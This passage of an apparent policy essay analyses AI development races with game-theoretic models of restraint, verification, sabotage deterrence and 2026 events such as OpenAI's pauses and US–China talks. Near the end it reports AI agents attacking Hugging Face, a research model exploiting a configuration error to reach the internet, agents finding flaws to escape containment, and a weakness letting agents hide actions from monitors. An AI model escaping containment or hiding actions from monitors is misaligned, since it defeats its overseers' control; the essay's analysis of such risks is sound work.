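Each member can instead correct for the curse privately, by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it a bad idea. In one example, the true values of projects and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. A person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated value is above 0, but if two people could act, each should require at least 0.54, and if four could, at least 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, therefore objects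 to treating the curse as a flaw that affects every kind of agent.

The third approach is to defer to the group, for instance by following existing laws or holding a vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following year.

Deference is harder to arrange between countries, because a country that follows its own laws can still act alone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a project that one of them will carry out regardless of the result. It is also unclear who should vote. Some organizations may be unable to build advanced AI because they thought it too dangerous and stopped trying. A vote among those still able to build it would leave them out and favor the optimists.

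An agreement that needs everyone's consent has the opposite weakness, because a single party can block it by mistake. If each of five parties has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, the treaty fails 23% of the time.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle itself, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support it, since many advances came from people who ignored the majority. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. They add that the curse is worse when an action is irreversible. A record of mostly reversible experiments is weak evidence about a technology that could kill everyone the first time it fails.

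### Private estimates in an assurance game

Two developers can also fail to hold back when their estimates are almost identical and both prefer mutual restraint. With a = 0.5 and e = 1, the build-or-abstain game is an assurance game at p = 0.4, and both abstaining is an equilibrium if both know p exactly. The failure can arise when each has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate and cannot see the other's.

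Game theorists call this a global game. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved that when two players each have two choices, this small uncertainty can leave only one rational outcome. As the errors shrink towards zero, the players must make the risk-dominant choice. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides, *Global Games*, describe that choice as roughly the best one for a player with a uniform belief about what the other will do, which here means thinking the rival is 50% likely to build.

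Applying this rule to the build-or-abstain game, a developer with a 50% chance of facing a builder should abstain if a − p is greater than pe/2, which means that

p < a/(1 + e/2).

With a = 0.5 and e = 1, p must be below 1/3, not just below a. At p = 0.4, both developers build and get 0.2 each, although they would have got 0.5 by abstaining.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the reasoning with an example about two investors, and the same steps work here. Suppose the developers' estimates have a standard error of one percentage point. A developer with an estimate of 0.51 builds regardless of what it expects its rival to do. One with an estimate of 0.49 would prefer that both abstain, but there is a 24% chance that its rival's estimate is above 0.5, so it can be at most 76% confident that its rival will abstain. It would need to be 96% confident to abstain itself, so it builds.

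A developer with an estimate of 0.48 can work this out, and it builds because its rival's estimate may be 0.49. The argument continues down to an estimate of 1/3, where a developer needs only 50% confidence in its rival and has it, because its rival's estimate is as likely to be below its own as above it.

Proving that developers abstain below 1/3 also requires working upwards from estimates so low that abstaining is best whatever the rival does. In this game, such estimates exist only if building has a cost. A tiny cost is enough, and a cost of 0.001 moves the cutoff only from 0.333 to 0.335. If building were free, developers would still build above 1/3, but below it they might either build or abstain.

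The table compares the highest p at which developers can both abstain when they know p with the cutoff when they have private estimates.

| Status quo value, a | Both know p | Private estimates, e = 0.2 | Private estimates, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Enmity does not affect the cutoff when both developers know p, but it does when their estimates are private. At a = 0.5 and p = 0.4, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 would lead both developers to abstain, even if no precaution could make the technology safer.

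Public evidence can help in a different way. Morris and Shin explain that news everyone sees also reveals what other people probably believe, which is why financial markets can react strongly when a central bank announces something traders already knew. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* finds that these results depend on how precise private information is relative to public information. If a public test showed that p was very close to 0.4, both developers could abstain, each knowing that the other had seen the result. They could also both build, so they would still need some way to reassure each other.

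### Learning about rivals and learning about the danger

Information about who is ahead has different effects from information about the danger. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, learning about capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. The model doesn't cover learning about the danger, because countries in it always know how much their precautions reduce the risk.

The historical cases include both possibilities. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and stayed out of the race. South Africa secretly built six weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own, perhaps because they did not know how far it had got. These cases illustrate the model but are a weak test of it, since countries also had other reasons for restraint, such as the threat of international retaliation.

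In the build-or-abstain game, learning about capabilities changes a developer's estimate of its chance of finishing first, while learning about the danger changes its estimate of p. The next table shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will abstain before it should abstain too, using the earlier formula for unequal developers with a = 0.5 and e = 1.

| Chance of finishing first | Confidence needed if p = 0.3 | Confidence needed if p = 0.1 |
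|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 18% |
| 50% | 43% | 11% |
| 10% | 13% | 2% |

If two developers thought they were level and then learn that one is far ahead, the leader needs more trust and its rival needs less. If they learn that p is 0.1 instead of 0.3, both need much less trust.

The Manhattan Project faced both kinds of uncertainty. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and asked the US government for a delay to check. Calculations showed this was improbable, but some worry remained until after the first test. The government pressed ahead partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the project if he had known Germany would fail.

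Beliefs about the race can also make it more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could lead countries to cut safety because they think a small advantage will decide the race. A country might do this even if it doesn't believe the hype but thinks its rival does. Similarly, a country that is less concerned about a disaster takes fewer precautions, and its rival responds by taking fewer too.

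None of these results show how countries would react to learning that precautions do not work, because Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that full precautions always work and leave the option of staying out of the race to future research.

### When evidence of danger changes what developers do

Developers don't have to agree on the exact danger to make the same choice. With a = 0.5 and e = 1, one developer might estimate p at 0.01 and another at 0.25, and both estimates are below the cutoff of 1/3. Evidence matters most if it reaches the most optimistic developer able to build, and it may have to be very strong to change that developer's mind.

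Suppose a public test gives a result that is four times as likely if the technology will fail as if it will succeed. A developer that had put p at 0.6 should lower its estimate to 0.27 and can now abstain. A developer that had put p at 0.95, roughly what the typical answer in Grace and colleagues' survey implies, should lower it only to 0.83. Three independent results of this strength would lower the second developer's estimate to 0.23. If the tests shared a flaw, the second and third results would count for less.

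Evidence can also backfire if developers think it applies only to their rivals. Suppose a developer puts both its own chance of success and its rival's at 0.05, so it has no saviour premium. It then concludes from a test that its rival's method is hopeless, but doesn't change its opinion of its own method. With D at 100, its premium rises from 0 to 5, which gives it more reason to deploy first. To discourage both developers, the evidence would have to show a problem that affects both methods.

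Some developers would build even if they accepted the evidence. A developer that values the present world at only 0.05 will build alone at p = 0.1, while one that values it at 0.5 will not. Better tests could not settle their disagreement about whether to build, because they already agree about the danger.

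## Choosing policies when safety spending does not work

A policy can reduce the danger by making the finished system safer or by making developers less likely to build it. When maximum precautions work (q = 1), most of the remedies in earlier sections make the system safer. When q is near 0, those remedies can do little to make it safer, so a policy helps mainly by keeping developers from building it.

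In the build-or-abstain game, a developer that thinks the chance of success, p, is lower than the value of the status quo, a, builds only out of distrust of its rival. A developer that thinks p is higher than a builds out of optimism, whatever its rival does. Lower enmity can reassure a distrustful developer but does not stop an optimistic one. A policy can stop an optimistic developer only by changing the developer's estimate of the danger, making building less rewarding or blocking the project.

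The table compares nine policies on this basis. The comparison is worked out here from the models in earlier sections.

| Policy | If precautions work (q = 1) | If they almost never work (q near 0) | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety subsidies | Developers take more precautions | Hardly any gain in safety, and building may become cheaper | Any developer |
| Sharing safety methods | Every system becomes safer | No working method to share, but evidence of failure can discourage building | Any developer |
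| Fewer developers | Less pressure to skimp | Fewer developers have to hold back, and fewer can misjudge the danger | The developers that merge, though outsiders can still build |
| Lower enmity | Less pressure to skimp | Less reason to build because a rival might | Each pair of serious rivals |
| Secrecy about capabilities | Can make teams more careful | Makes it easier to break an agreement | Any developer |
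| Prize sharing | Less pressure to skimp | Less to gain by building first | Every developer that could win |
| Liability | Makes precautions pay | Acts as a charge on building, if somebody collects it in advance | Every capable developer |
| Verified limits on development | Stops developers from cutting precautions | Keeps the present world for as long as the limit holds | Every capable developer |
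| Threats to disable a rival's project | Might stop a safe system | Makes building less likely to pay | A state able to find and disable each project, with or without the builder's consent |

Which developers take part matters more when q is near 0. Suppose five developers are equally likely to finish first, and each would choose a precaution level of 0.5. If q = 1 and a subsidy lets four of them take full precautions without losing speed, the risk falls from 50% to 10%, because only the fifth can still cause a disaster. If q = 0.05 and four of them agree not to build, the fifth builds anyway and the risk is 97.5%. The agreement only adds a delay equal to the extra time the fifth developer needs to finish, which could be many years if it is far behind but almost nothing if it is level with the others.

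### Subsidies, shared methods and secrecy

A safety subsidy can do harm if only developers that build can claim it. In the build-or-abstain game with a = 0.5, e = 1 and a building cost of 0.05, a developer abstains whatever its rival does when p is below 0.1. If a subsidy covers half the building cost, the developer does so only when p is below 0.05. At p = 0.07, a developer that would have abstained now builds if its rival does. A government could avoid this by paying for safety research whether or not the recipient builds.

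Developers that have no working safety method can still tell each other that their methods failed. A developer that sees only its own failure may suppose that a rival has found something better, or that the next idea will work. If five developers pool their results and all five have failed, the most optimistic of them has more reason to reconsider. Partial successes are riskier to share, because Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a modest improvement in safety can persuade a country to deploy.

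Secrecy about capabilities has little benefit when safety spending does not work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between two evenly matched enemies, hiding everyone's capabilities lowers the risk by about 17 percentage points when q = 1 but by less than one point when q = 0.05. Secrecy also makes an agreement not to build harder to maintain, because such an agreement depends on each side seeing what the other is doing.

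### Fewer developers, shared prizes and charges on building

Merging developers still helps when safety spending does not work, but now because fewer developers could build by mistake. With the independent 5% error rate from the previous section, merging five developers into two cuts the chance that at least one builds by mistake from 23% to 10%. Developers can also trust each other more easily. If each rival has an 80% chance of holding back, a developer with four rivals can be only 41% confident that all of them will, compared with 80% for a developer with one.

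However, the merged organization must remain free not to build. Katzke and Futerman note that some people have suggested a single international project to build superintelligence, and others a global moratorium. If precautions work, a single project could take its time and build safely. If p can never exceed 0.05, a single project that is determined to finish has at least a 95% chance of causing a disaster.

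Friendlier relations matter most when developers overestimate their chances. If both know that p is 0.05, each will abstain at e = 1 if it is only about 5% confident that its rival will too, so reducing enmity makes little difference. In the previous section's example, where both put p at about 0.4, lower enmity was enough to make them abstain.

Prize sharing makes rivals less afraid of losing and makes winning less valuable, so it can stop a mildly optimistic developer from building. Suppose that a = 0.5 and that giving away part of the prize lowers the value of a developer's own success from 1 to 0.75. A developer that estimates p at 0.6 now expects 0.45 from building alone, so it abstains. One that estimates p at 0.95 expects 0.71 and still builds.

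A large enough charge on building could stop both developers. The one with an estimate of 0.95 would abstain only if the charge exceeded 0.45, which is nearly all the value it places on the present world. A company would struggle to post a deposit of that size, and no authority could collect one from a great power. An outright limit on development avoids the need to set a price, but somebody still has to enforce it.

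### What a limit has to verify

When safety spending does not work, inspectors have an easier job in one respect. Under an agreement not to build, they only have to establish that nobody is working on a system above the limit, whereas an agreement to take precautions requires them to judge how well each developer trains and tests its systems.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that inspections could work. They expect a superintelligence project to need so much computing power that only rich states with AI companies, data centers and chip factories could attempt one, and they think a state probably could not hide it. They also expect such a project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. They argue that inspections have worked best in the past for weapons with these two features.

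However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Both claims can be true because an inspector can count data centers and chips without being able to measure what the model running on them can do. A limit on computing power is therefore easier to check than a limit on capability.

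A limit on computing power becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because developers can then build a more dangerous system with the same chips. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also restrict research into algorithms. The difference from civilian AI may also be smaller than Katzke and Futerman expect, because a company can use the same data center to serve customers and to train its next model.

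Inspectors could not rely on developers' own records either. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. A developer with such a weakness might break a limit without knowing it.

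The point at which a limit applies also matters. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would help if the danger began with release, but they would have come too late to prevent an OpenAI research model from gaining access to the internet in September 2026, while it was still inside the company.

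A limit also needs a condition for ending it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, it called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition is a delay if safety turns out to be achievable, and permanent if not, because the condition is then never met. People who disagree about q can therefore sign the same text.

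The institute's March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A pause with a fixed end gives no such protection, because it expires whether or not anything has become safer. The weakness of the 2025 wording is that scientists could agree and be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues see the same danger in safety research that looks convincing but contains unnoticed errors.

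### Detecting a breach in time

A simple extension of the build-or-abstain game gives the amount of detection an agreement needs. Suppose one developer breaks the limit while its rival keeps to it. With probability d, inspectors discover the project in time to stop it. The developer then returns to the status quo but pays a penalty, F. Otherwise it finishes the system and gets its own estimate of p. Breaking the limit is not worthwhile if

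d ≥ (p − a)/(p − a + F).

The table gives the minimum chance of detection when a = 0.5. A penalty of 0.5 would cancel out everything the developer values about the present world.

| Developer's estimate of p | Penalty of 0.05 | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 69% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.3 | None needed | None needed | None needed |

A developer with an estimate of 0.3 has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. Inspections matter to it because they show that its rival is not cheating. For the two optimists, inspections also have to deter cheating. The formula does not include the actual danger, so a developer that wrongly trusts its own precautions is as hard to deter as one that is right to trust them.

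The simplest penalty for a breach is to end the agreement, after which everyone races. This hardly deters the developer that most needs deterring. With e = 1, a developer that estimates p at 0.95 expects 0.475 from a race and 0.5 from the status quo, so it loses only 0.025 if its breach ends the agreement. Inspectors would have to stop its breaches about 95% of the time to deter it.

Governments also have to find a secret project early enough to stop it. Suppose the project takes 12 months, governments need three months to stop it once they know about it, and inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering it in any month. The chance of discovering it in time is then 61%. If better chips and algorithms shorten the project to six months, that chance falls to 27%.

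More intrusive inspections would help. If inspectors had a 25% chance of discovering a project each month, they would have a 92% chance of catching the 12-month project in time and a 58% chance of catching the six-month one. Negotiators could also set the limit further below the dangerous level. If a cheater needed 24 months to get from the limit to a dangerous system, inspectors with a 10% monthly chance of discovery would have an 89% chance of catching the project in time. But a lower limit would also forbid systems that are useful and fairly safe.

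### Threatening to disable a rival's project

States could try to deter one another without a treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* summarizes this work and a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project as suggesting that the United States and China might keep cooperating because each could sabotage or destroy the other's data centers.

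Unlike a subsidy, a threat to attack a rival's project becomes more credible as safety gets harder to achieve. Suppose country A is building AI and country B can attack the project, with a 70% chance of disabling it and a 30% chance of starting a war that leaves both with nothing. Let a = 0.5 and e = 0.2, so the two are on fairly good terms. If p = 0.95, B expects 0.76 by letting A finish and 0.40 by attacking, so its threat is not credible. If p = 0.05, B expects 0.04 by letting A finish and 0.25 by attacking, so its threat is credible. At e = 1, B should attack at any p, because it expects nothing from letting A finish.

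These numbers are invented, but they show why the threat suits a technology that nobody can make safe. They also show a drawback, because when q = 1 a sufficiently hostile rival would attack a project that was going to succeed.

Whether the threat deters A depends on what A loses if B carries it out. The formula for breaches applies here, with the chance of disabling the project in place of the chance of detection. If A estimates p at 0.95 and loses nothing when its project is disabled, it will try even when B succeeds 95% of the time. When B succeeds 70% of the time, A is deterred only if it loses more than 0.19 on each failed attempt. Wrecked data centers might be a large enough loss. If not, deterrence depends on the risk of war, which has to be above 21% in this example.

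In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman treated attacks of this kind as a reason not to race. Superintelligence might let a country destroy its rivals' nuclear forces or shield itself from them, so a nuclear power could see another's project as a threat to its survival. It might then attack data centers and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. The attack would have to come before the project was finished. In their view, a country can race without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries do not understand what is at stake, cannot see the project or think they can still win.

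The same facts can therefore support deterrence or lead to war. If both countries understand the threat and hold back, neither has to attack. If one of them doubts the threat, or has already spent so much that it will not stop, the other must attack or give way.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives further reasons to expect mistakes. Countries that cannot count AI systems accurately may disagree about who is ahead, and both may go into a crisis expecting to win. A country might also not know that a rival has already compromised its computers, in which case the rival's secret capability cannot deter it.

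False alarms are a particular problem because destroying a data center is hard to undo. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a country is running a forbidden project. Its rival's intelligence services would detect such a project 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there was none. Only 27% of alarms would be real. An inspector who gets an alarm can ask for another visit. If a country attacks on the same evidence, it will usually hit an innocent target.

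Sabotage also sets a project back without making the next one safer, so a country that relies on it has to keep watching and be ready to attack for as long as anyone can rebuild.

### Objections to limits

Critics of a moratorium often object that the other side will not stop. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose head had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

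This objection to stopping alone is strong when AI is likely to go well. In the build-or-abstain game with e = 1, a developer that abstains while its rival builds loses pe/2, which is 0.475 at p = 0.95. At p = 0.05 it loses only 0.025, because the rival's AI will most likely cause a disaster rather than give the rival an advantage. The objection is therefore much weaker for anyone who thinks safety is out of reach, though it may still persuade a government that thinks otherwise. It is also uncertain whether China intends to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and warns the United States against provoking it to start.

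Secret projects are a more lasting difficulty. The argument that they can be detected assumes that they need large data centers, but the size they need may shrink. A limit could thus be easy to enforce in its first years but much harder later, which is a problem if safety never improves and the limit has to last indefinitely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that advanced AI systems could help monitor arms control agreements. However, inspectors would have to trust those systems, and the world lacks trustworthy advanced AI when q is near 0.

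Another objection to limits is that they concentrate power, as Bostrom feared. But winning the race would concentrate power too, which Katzke and Futerman count among the dangers of racing. A government therefore has to compare the power an inspectorate would have with the power the owner of a superintelligence would have. If p is tiny, there will usually be no winner, so the danger of a winner holding too much power will seldom arise.

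*Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading firms. That depends on the form of the limit. A freeze on all development would lock in the leaders' advantage, while a ceiling would let followers catch up to the ceiling. This happens in the paper's pacing strategy, where the follower races while the leader waits. But a ceiling would also put more developers within reach of the dangerous level, so inspectors would have more of them to watch.

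Limits also mean losing the benefits of the forbidden systems. The build-or-abstain game represents this loss as a low status quo value, a. A government can raise a without building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman suggest that several narrow systems, each superhuman in its own field, might bring economic benefits similar to those of general AI, and that a country can keep a broad technological lead without racing to superintelligence. If such systems raised a from 0.3 to 0.5, developers with private estimates and e = 1 would abstain whenever p was below 0.33, rather than only when it was below 0.2. Building narrow systems is one of the few measures a country can take alone that does not depend on making superintelligence safe.

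### OpenAI's pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources into safety.

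A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws, tightened its networks and resumed training on October 1 with internet access barred. The pause had lasted 11 days.

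Both pauses were delays by a single developer, OpenAI. Neither depended on what rivals did, so they were not coordination, and OpenAI always meant to continue, so they were not abstention. OpenAI treated safety as unfinished work that staff, computing power and a little time could complete.

The September pause gives some support to that view, since the company found and fixed real faults within days. But the faults were in the barriers around the models. Stronger barriers make escape harder without changing what a model would do if it got out, and barriers that contain present models may not contain much more capable ones. The repairs are evidence that spending improves the containment of present systems, but q for superhuman systems remains about as uncertain as before. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards,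 but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

A firm can pause this briefly without any agreement and lose little profit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with α = 2 as in the earlier examples, a firm that stops for 11 days has about 6% less profit afterwards than if it had not stopped, while a firm that stops for a year has 86% less. OpenAI's readiness to pause for days is therefore weak evidence about whether it would stop for as long as an unsolved safety problem might require.

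### Calls to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

This proposal for coordinated delay assumes that safety will advance while developers hold back capabilities, so Amodei, like OpenAI, treated safety as unfinished. If safety does not advance at all, developers that advance capabilities only as fast as safety must stop altogether, which is more than any of these leaders endorsed.

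Developers' support for a slowdown is weak evidence about which game they are playing, because they prefer mutual restraint to a race in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to praise a slowdown and then break it, and others can't detect the breach without checking what it is doing inside its data centers.

More than 1,300 computer scientists addressed that gap in an open letter. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they asked Washington to support international work on methods for controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops. Their proposal would provide the means to coordinate but would not itself slow anyone down. It also depends less on optimism about safety than Amodei's proposal does, because inspectors would need much the same tools to enforce a permanent limit as a temporary one.

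### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to continue it during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and a next round in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also expected it to meet by November.

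US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out what it would cover on November 10. He expected the countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. In remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that one aim was to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems and that competition would continue.

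Neither country has agreed to delay or abstain, so the dialogue is at most preparation for coordination. They are discussing AI as a risk to manage, and nothing in Bessent's account suggests that either government thinks safety is unattainable.

Sharing information about safety could still reduce the danger if safety is out of reach. Shared tests that reveal failures can lower an optimist's estimate of p, the chance that building the AI is safe. A channel for reporting incidents would give each government a reason to believe that the other also knows about an accident, which makes mutual restraint easier in an assurance game. If the channel carried only reassuring news, it could make building look safer than it is.

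Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent disclosed this in a television interview and that no written statement included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement is a form of coordination, but it restricts how armed forces use AI, not how capable the systems may become. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which seems to rule out an international limit for now.

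The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Caixin still described it as upcoming three days before that date, and it remains unconfirmed whether the meeting took place.

On November 22, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote the sabotage proposal with two others, published an essay saying he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence. He called on researchers to leave the "default path" and develop technology that gives people more autonomy, which treats the problem as difficult but open. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and went further, with VOA quoting her call for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. This is a call for abstention, with no stated condition for lifting the ban. An American law would directly bind only developers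 under American jurisdiction, so it would prevent superintelligence only if every other capable country also held back.
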